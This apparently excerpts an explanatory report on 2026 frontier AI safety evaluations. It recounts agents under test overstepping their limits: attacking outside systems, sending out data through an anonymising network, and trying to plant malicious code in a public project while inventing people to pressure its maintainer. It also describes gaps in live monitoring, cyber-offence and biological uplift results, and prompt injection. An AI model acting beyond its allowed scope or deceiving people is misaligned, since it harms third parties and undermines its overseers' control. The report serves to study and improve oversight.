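Anthropic's search missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The first three cases involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

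Even someone who finds the right transcript can misread it. Anthropic said in July that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, because the model had written this in its reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic regretted making such a strong claim. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's live monitors caught this case, but it found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed it because the reasoning was so persuasive. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

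UK AISI found its problem fastest. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, and on 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it.

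Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Later that day they cut off all users' access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But the agents' activity had been going on since 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the activity was caught by general network security.

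### Tighter tests and their cost

UK AISI announced three changes. Its testers must now justify internet access for each cyber evaluation instead of granting it by default, and finer network controls will limit what the agents can reach. The institute is also adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Evaluation designers are to assume that a capable model may overstep its limits, restrict in advance how far it could get, and check that the task has a legitimate solution.

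In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour, and it expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, though OpenAI already knew what to look for when it designed the monitoring.

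Better-behaved models will still need such controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But in September, UK AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did in the same kind of simulation.

Stricter isolation makes tests less realistic. Real attackers look things up, download tools and use passwords that have leaked online. A model in a sealed sandbox can do none of this, so testers may miss a capability that depends on outside resources. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, made this argument in TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026). The article points out that Irregular's own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet, so Lahav has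 an interest in the matter, but his point about measurement can still be right. However, sealing the sandbox also stops models from finding the answers online, which makes their successes easier to trust.

Developers are trying to keep some of the realism. Anthropic now denies internet access by default, but will consider exceptions if it can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its scope. OpenAI limits high-risk work to a cached internet service, and allows that only when a specific task needs it. Saved pages can supply a manual, but testing with them can't show how a model would fare against a live company with active defenders.

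Live monitoring can distort the results too. If a monitor ends a run at the first forbidden action, testers can't learn whether the attack would have worked. They should record that run as unfinished, not failed, because otherwise a model that kept trying to break out would look less capable than one that stayed inside and solved a few easy tasks.

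## What have expert-led tests found in cybersecurity?

OpenAI's experts found one dangerous hacking capability, in the model GPT-6 Astra, before the public could use it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the company's two capability levels. It had concluded this the night before, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical, and it released the model on 3 September.

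The alarm led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The company had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It held back the larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a big one only on 28 August. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

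OpenAI therefore identified the capability only after Astra had it. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High, and it based its August announcement on tests of Astra rather than a forecast from earlier models.

### A browser and an operating system

The most important tests took place in a laboratory, on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and to use them to take control. They supplied the goal, the source code, working copies of the software and a few common tools. Astra also had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 helper agents, called subagents.

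Security researchers who use AI in this kind of work usually point it at a part of the program they know well and steer it away from dead ends. The supervise-only rule prevented OpenAI's experts from doing either.

After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. If nobody had checked, OpenAI would have counted a success against an easier target than the browser people use. The 12 hours don't measure how long it would take to attack the official release from scratch, because Astra started with an attack that nearly worked.

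In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly. On 1 September it wrote that Astra had combined several flaws, but its system card two days later describes an attack that used only one of the flaws Astra had found. The difference hardly affects the verdict, but outsiders can't check which account is right because OpenAI has withheld the product names and methods to protect systems that may still be vulnerable.

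### What two targets can establish

A working exploit is some of the strongest possible evidence that a model can break into a particular piece of software. It is much weaker evidence about how many other systems the model could break into, which matters because one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical requires working zero-day exploits in "many" hardened systems. A model that could defeat only 22% of such systems would still succeed against both of two randomly chosen targets about one time in twenty.

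OpenAI's experts also picked the targets rather than sampling them at random. Astra had the source code for both the browser and the operating system, which an attacker wouldn't have for much commercial software. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" of these long tests, but it gives results only for those two targets. If Astra failed against others, its success rate was lower than two out of two.

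OpenAI's automated tests supply some of the missing breadth. One of them, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI runs internally. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so Astra must have exploited at least nine that the software's maintainers didn't know about. Astra exploited four of the five runtimes, which are programs that run other programs' code, but only five of the 14 programs that read files and one of the three that control outgoing traffic. OpenAI doesn't rely on any of this software as its main defence, so the successes don't count as break-ins to hardened systems.

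Another benchmark, SRE-Bench, is relevant to the objection about source code because it tests whether models can work out how a program functions from its compiled form alone. It uses 262 files built from 19 private programs. With four tries at each, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it unlikely that Astra depends on having the source code, though understanding a program isn't the same as breaking into it.

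Together, these findings justify treating Astra as Critical. A developer that waited for successes against ten or twenty hardened systems would have a firmer basis for the word "many", but in the meantime it would have weaker protections around a model that could already defeat two.

### An outside firm's results

OpenAI also had the security firm Irregular test Astra without public internet access. The largest part of that work used FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Irregular plants no flaws in the targets. It gives the model a goal that graders can verify, and the model has to work out how to reach it.

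Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups the success rates by how hard the firm had expected each challenge to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so experts' difficulty ratings seem to be only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. The Elite challenges do seem to be substantially harder. Astra failed all seven, which would have had only about a 3% chance of happening if it could solve them as often as the Hard ones. But a model that could solve one in five would still fail all seven about 21% of the time, so this result doesn't show that Astra is incapable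 of solving such challenges.

The flaws Astra found included one in a widely used database system that let Astra run commands on the server. Another, in an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

Astra improved much more at some parts of hacking than at others. In simulated operations with many stages, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. In tasks that required avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. An attacker who can break in but can't stay hidden is still dangerous, but less so if defenders are monitoring the system.

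A reader could easily overestimate the improvement from Sol to Astra by comparing success rates from different sets of challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. Astra's success rate is four times that older rate, but two and a half times Sol's rate when both are measured on the same set of challenges.

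Irregular's report on Sol gave little indication of how capable the next model would be. The firm judged Sol only slightly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had already found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found. Irregular also noted Sol's "clear limitations against hardened targets". Anyone projecting from the difference between those two models would have expected another modest gain.

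One of Sol's successes points to a danger that a threshold about zero-days can miss. Developers had fixed a bug in a program's source code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol identified the fix as a possible security patch and had a working attack on the unrepaired version within five hours of the fix. Users received the repaired version four days later. The bug wasn't strictly a zero-day, because the maintainers knew about it, but nobody running the program could have been protected when Sol completed the attack.

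### Did Irregular and OpenAI disagree?

Irregular wrote that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems at first to conflict with OpenAI's verdict, which was based on attacks against a hardened browser and operating system.

Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", and the two testers set up their targets differently. In Irregular's browser challenge, Astra found and exploited a flaw in the part of the browser that runs web pages' code. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the same attack on an ordinary user would also have needed to escape the sandbox. OpenAI saw a more serious browser attack, because its experts required Astra to escape the sandbox and it did so against the official release.

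Irregular may also have elicited less of the model's capability. OpenAI gave Astra web access, source code and dozens of subagents, and let it work for more than a day on a single target. Irregular usually has only two or three days to run a whole set of evaluations. Irregular's hardest targets may also have been harder than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's finding was not a false alarm under any of these explanations, because experts confirmed that the exploits worked. Another team's failure against different targets doesn't change that. But Irregular's results weaken the claim that Astra could break into "many" hardened systems, since it failed at most of the Medium and Hard challenges too. A company that had seen only Irregular's report might reasonably have left Astra at High, and the outside test would then have contributed to a missed detection even though every number in it was correct.

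### Zero Energy

OpenAI's other condition for Critical is that a model can carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. The best evidence on this comes from UK AISI, which builds cyber ranges, or simulated networks for models to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results from UK AISI's hardest range so far.

The designers of earlier ranges left a weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has no such route and, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was meant to test whether models could discover and exploit a way in that nobody had planted. Human expertise went into designing the network, and the models then worked through it without help.

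Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Each model started on one computer with a connection to the network but no login, and UK AISI gave it only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

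GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though UK AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

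The newer model was also much cheaper to run. Its median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the original Astra. OpenAI rates both models as Critical, so the label doesn't reflect the roughly 60% drop in the cost of an attack.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and no human team's time on Zero Energy is available for a fair comparison. Some coverage compared the run with the five months UK AISI needed to create the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it.

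Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model can beat this network reliably. A model that beat it only three times in four would have about a 3% chance of succeeding all twelve times. But all of the runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on another one. OpenAI's tests covered two different targets but had only one reported success on each, so they are weaker evidence of reliability.

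UK AISI also misconfigured the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. The models still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. UK AISI regards the results as support for OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition about carrying out an attack from end to end. That reading is a little generous, since the models didn't have to complete the opening stage. However, real attackers often get past that stage with a stolen password or a deceptive email, and what the models did afterwards is harder to dismiss. The next version of the range will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

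A bigger limitation is that Zero Energy had no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, though its computers had software that blocks attacks automatically. The test therefore can't show whether Astra could stay hidden from such staff. Astra scored no better than Sol on avoiding detection in Irregular's tests, which suggests that this might be its weak point.

The same word, "hardened", covered quite different defences in these tests.

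| Test | Defences in place | Defences missing | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, browser, first attempt | Most likely the main ones, including the sandbox | Some protections found in the real product | Escaped the sandbox in 29 hours |
| OpenAI, browser, official release | Those of the public product | None reported | Escaped the sandbox after 12 more hours |
| OpenAI, operating system | A hardened configuration | None reported, but Astra began with an ordinary user's access | Full control within 12 hours |
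| Irregular, browser | Those of an ordinary product, apart from the sandbox | The sandbox | Ran code inside the browser only |
| UK AISI, company network | Encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, automatic protection | Security staff, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, the intended outer barrier | Control of the research section in all 11 completed runs |

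Other simplifications could have made the task harder or easier. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer places to attack but also less to search through. UK AISI expects that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling" in a description quoted by Thesis9. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

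UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, at least four days before the launch, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI already knew that the model's predecessor was Critical, so the test confirmed a danger before release but wasn't the first sign of it. The public got the Zero Energy results for the original Astra almost three months after that model's release.

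The range's pass rate rose from zero for Sol to 100% for both versions of Astra, so it gave no early warning. A test gives early warning of a capability only if weaker models solve part of it. Sol's progress before it failed might have been a more useful sign than the failure. Henry de Zoete, who runs UK AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### Claude Mythos Preview

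In April 2026, four months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software. UK AISI reported the same month that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small simulated company network.

The Last Ones was a much easier target than Zero Energy. It had weak defences and a planted attack route, but an attack still took 32 steps, and the security company Rubrik (2026) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The first version of Claude Mythos that UK AISI tested completed the attack in three of ten attempts. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version completed it in six of ten and was also the first model to get through Cooling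 Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to conclude much about the improvement on The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had completed it before.

Mythos Preview wasn't far ahead of its competitors for long. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts according to Rubrik and three of ten according to Yellow. On UK AISI's set of expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Anthropic could restrict access to its own model, but it couldn't prevent other developers' models from gaining similar capabilities.

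The Last Ones contained a route that its designers had planted, whereas in OpenAI's expert-led tests Astra had to find unknown flaws in the browser and the operating system as well as exploit them. UK AISI's results justified caution about Mythos Preview, but they didn't show that it could do what Astra did in August.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, recognised the capability in a finished or nearly finished model and acted before general release. But the April result gave other developers an early warning by showing that a model could carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network. About four months later, OpenAI warned about a model that could defeat well-defended software. UK AISI responded to the April result by building harder ranges, and has since had to raise its forecasts of hacking ability repeatedly.

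## What have expert teams found in biology and chemistry?

OpenAI's experts could test Astra's browser attack by running it, but nobody can test a biological weapon that way. Making a dangerous pathogen to check a model's instructions would be reckless and, in most countries, a crime. Experts instead assess written plans, answers to technical questions, and harmless tasks that need some of the same skills.

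Any of these substitutes can mislead. A specialist may approve a plan that would fail in the laboratory, or dismiss as hopeless one that a patient team might be able to repair. Since nobody carries out the plans, a red team can't easily learn how often its graders are wrong. Testers also keep the details secret, for good reason, so outsiders usually see only scores and a short description.

The stand-in tasks can be very different from making a weapon. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in biology by asking it to predict how mutations would change the activity of a well-studied human protein, and how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve over 30 days. It used unpublished laboratory data so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Astra stayed below the indicative thresholds on all four tests, scoring 0.40 on the protein task against a threshold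 of 0.60. But OpenAI wrote that the thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The conclusion that Astra hadn't reached the Critical level therefore depends on their judgement of how much skill at a harmless task would matter in a harmful one.

Attackers also benefit from the similarity between harmless and harmful research. Anthropic warns that sophisticated users know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

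### From expert conversations to controlled trials

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes one of the earliest exercises, which involved more than 150 hours of work with leading biosecurity experts over six months. The experts mostly talked to a model. They began by defining what information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be, since an attacker needs many correct pieces of information, not just one alarming answer. They then questioned the model through a secure interface without the usual monitoring, and learned to jailbreak it.

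The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small at the time but could become real within two to three years. In May 2025, not quite two years later, the company could no longer rule out that a new model would seriously help someone seeking a biological weapon. That partly fits the forecast, although Anthropic had not established that the danger was real.

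The 2023 exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much the model helped beyond what a search engine offers. Anthropic called that comparison an important next experiment, and two other organisations published versions of it in January 2024.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND had 12 teams of three people plan an attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the groups. Teams with one chatbot did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly better. All the plans had serious flaws. The chatbots still had their safeguards, and refusals hindered the teams using them, so the study measured the help a public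 product gave more than the knowledge in the models. With so few teams, it could have detected only a very large effect.

OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken some biology. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Each comparison was between two groups of 25, which gives only about an 80% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) and less than a 50% chance of detecting a moderate one.

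Both studies reassured many readers, but they were better evidence that the models of 2023 didn't greatly improve an amateur's chances than that the models gave no help. Later studies tested much stronger models, more often with refusals removed, and a few had people do real laboratory work.

### Better plans, but not better bench work

Anthropic's next published trials had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In March 2025, *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that novices with the company's latest model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Biodefence experts who examined the same model disagreed about how much it had improved.

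The results for Claude Opus 4, two months later, were more worrying. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, and those with a version of the model without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold then in force, and it released the model under its stricter ASL-3 protections. But one uncorrected mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent plan, so a score can more than double without the plan's chance of working rising nearly as much.

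Experts also benefit from using AI models. In Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. But in a trial where participants planned a catastrophe, the model's help did not lead to any plan that was both much better and credible to carry out, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the model's system card.

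Two studies from February 2026 seem to conflict. In Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where that comparison was possible.

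In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. An earlier laboratory trial, with just ten novices, also found no significant difference.

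| Study | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Plan an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answer questions about making a biological threat | 0.88 points more accurate (biologists) and 0.25 (students) out of ten, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Plan how to acquire a weapon | 63% against 25% |
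| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | Solve biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Do harmless laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the studies measured different things. A novice can copy a model's answers into a written test but has to do lab work by hand. Someone who understands every step of a procedure may still contaminate the cells.

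The novices also used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. This gap is probably wider in laboratory work, where people must first notice what has gone wrong and describe it to the model, than on tasks where they only have to type in an answer.

The laboratory result is also less definite than it looks, because very few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected a statistically significant effect less than a third of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances.

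The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that those models didn't turn novices into competent virologists within a few weeks, but weak evidence about Astra or Mythos 5.2.

### Full marks for an answer that might not work

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and OpenAI summarises the results in the model's system card. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's practical virology test, the highest score SecureBio had yet seen on it. Tests of biological knowledge alone would have shown little change from GPT-5.6 Sol, since Astra matched that model on a test about human pathogens and scored six points lower on another knowledge test.

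Astra improved more on long tasks. When SecureBio asked the helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within the limits on time and computing power.

The most troubling result came from the task of getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks. Astra's average score was 0.728, almost the same as Sol's 0.726, but one of Astra's responses was the first to earn full marks both for strategy and for getting the DNA pieces past the checks. SecureBio's experts read that response and were unsure whether it would work in practice, because they had concerns about its efficiency and reliability.

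Nobody can responsibly place the order to check, so it remains unclear whether the result was a hit or a false alarm. The average didn't reveal it either, although a model's best response can matter more than its typical one for this kind of danger.

Anthropic found that the automated grader for an older version of this test might reject approaches that could work and pass others that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. It doubts that the scores are a good measure of biological success and plans to stop reporting them.

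SecureBio's doubts had little effect on how OpenAI classified Astra. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology, which means it might meaningfully help novices create known threats. Astra had passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, though it passed one of those three only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI calls the classification a precaution and says further laboratory trials could change it.

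### How Anthropic decided on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic was also being cautious when it classified its models as CB-1, meaning able to help people with basic training make known weapons. It wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, passed the CB-1 threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.22. On the DNA-screening test, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold and applied the protections despite the uncertainty.

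The CB-2 threshold, which covers new weapons, was harder to assess. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace one of the world's few leading specialists. It concluded that Mythos 5 couldn't, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

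The red team for Mythos 5.1 included specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. They mostly used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot with web search and research tools. Each expert developed a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rated it on two scales.

The uplift scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. A 2 meant the model saved the expert meaningful time, and a 3 meant using it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The feasibility scale ran from 0, for fundamental errors in several steps, to 3, for a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without major changes.

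The biologists' median uplift rating was 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Most scenarios were rated largely feasible, but this doesn't show that the model could have produced them without an expert's guidance.

Anthropic also gave the task to its own STEM fellows, who weren't biosecurity specialists. Graders found their plans only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the protocols and logistics. The fellows said they needed their scientific training just to ask useful questions. The contrast suggests that the experts' scenarios were feasible partly because of what the experts themselves contributed.

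Anthropic considered several weaknesses disqualifying. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely offered anything reviewers thought was new, and it kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. Its strategic judgement was poor. It accepted the user's framing, gave optimistic plans, and dismissed real obstacles until somebody challenged it. It also failed to account for how errors build up over a long project.

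The red team gave two more reasons for the verdict. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported the conclusions of real papers. It also got technical details wrong. Some of its plans ignored limits on staff or laboratory space, and some of its confident figures turned out to be guesses.

These weaknesses are not equally strong evidence that the model falls short of CB-2. Users who knew the subject often caught the model's mistakes, while others carried them forward. The mistakes are therefore a reason to worry less about novices, but the well-funded, highly trained team described in CB-2 could catch some of them. The model's lack of new ideas is a better reason for the verdict, because a team without a leading specialist can't easily make up for it.

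Another exercise came closer to testing whether the model could replace a specialist. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

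Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This finding is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's CB-2 verdict, but five teams is a very small sample, and a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily one of the best in the world. The specialists also noticed a genetic trade-off that the model had missed.

The automated tests also suggested greater capability. In a challenge to predict and design RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 matched the strongest of 57 people a biotechnology company had tested since 2018. Anthropic treats success on such tests as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so it based its decision on the red team's findings.

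The red team was small given how much depended on it. MCNAIR, whose outside review agreed with the verdict, noted that it may have had fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated chemical weapons. If one in four suitable chemists would have given the model a 4, a panel of three would have had a 42% chance of including none of them. Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only snapshot had worse judgement than the finished model, which would make the experts' ratings too low. It says this modestly reduces its confidence.

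OpenAI also gives chemistry less attention than biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both fields. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could therefore go undetected.

By November, the teams were saving more time, but their plans still scored low for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of another 16-hour exercise, in which participants used Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the participants would have needed 15 working days to match their reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 cut the time by a factor of about 7.5, compared with about 4 for Opus 5.5. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

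Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have changed the verdict. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic defines its rating scales in advance but hasn't published an uplift or feasibility score that would count as crossing the threshold. It has hedged against a wrong verdict by applying wider restrictions on biology research to Mythos 5 and its successors than it had applied to weaker models on the basis of CB-1 alone.

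### Does tacit knowledge still protect us?

Many of the reassuring judgements depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A virologist may be able to tell by looking at a dish that the cells are unhealthy, but not be able to explain how. If making a weapon takes years of such experience, a model trained only on written accounts of the work can't help a novice very much.

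History gives this view some support. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley argues that state programmes with plenty of money and scientists struggled because skills didn't transfer easily between people and laboratories. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead. The novices in the 2026 laboratory trial mostly failed as well, whether or not they had AI help.

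Brent and McKelvey, in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), think this is falsely reassuring. They point to people who did difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who taught himself to make explosives before his 2011 attack. They also argue that scientists have already written down much of the knowledge that others call tacit. After questioning three models from 2024, they judged that the models could accurately guide a user through making a known virus.

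Their evidence has the usual weakness of biological red teaming, because they assessed the instructions but nobody carried them out. Explosives are also an imperfect comparison for biology, since living material can die, mutate or become contaminated. Still, they have identified a real ambiguity in the term "tacit knowledge". It can mean knowledge that nobody can put into words, or knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, which a model can learn once somebody does.

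OpenAI says that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices, but it tests for both with written questions. For one test, biologists described laboratory procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes, and asked what had gone wrong. Astra scored 48%, above the 36% that OpenAI uses as its threshold for a strong expert. This supports Brent and McKelvey's argument about troubleshooting, much of which can evidently be put into words, but the test doesn't measure a novice's manual skill.

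In the laboratory trial, five people finished the core tasks using only the internet, so inexperience wasn't an absolute barrier even without AI. A low success rate offers some protection against a lone amateur, but less against a group that can recruit many people or keep trying for years.

The need for laboratory skills does not protect against people who already have them. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Trained scientists might gain more from a model than novices do, because they can spot its mistakes and carry out its better suggestions. The published laboratory trials have tested novices, while experts have only written plans and answered questions, so nobody has measured how much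 a current model helps a trained biologist with laboratory work.

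## Do human experts find what automated tests miss?

Expert judgement settled several of the close calls in biology, but it is slow and expensive, so developers are automating more of their testing. Some of the software runs fixed benchmarks. Other programs, called automated attackers and often language models themselves, adjust each attempt based on the response to the last one, much as a person would.

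Most studies that compare human testers with automated tests concern safeguards, and many use prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will act against its user's wishes.

### People against software

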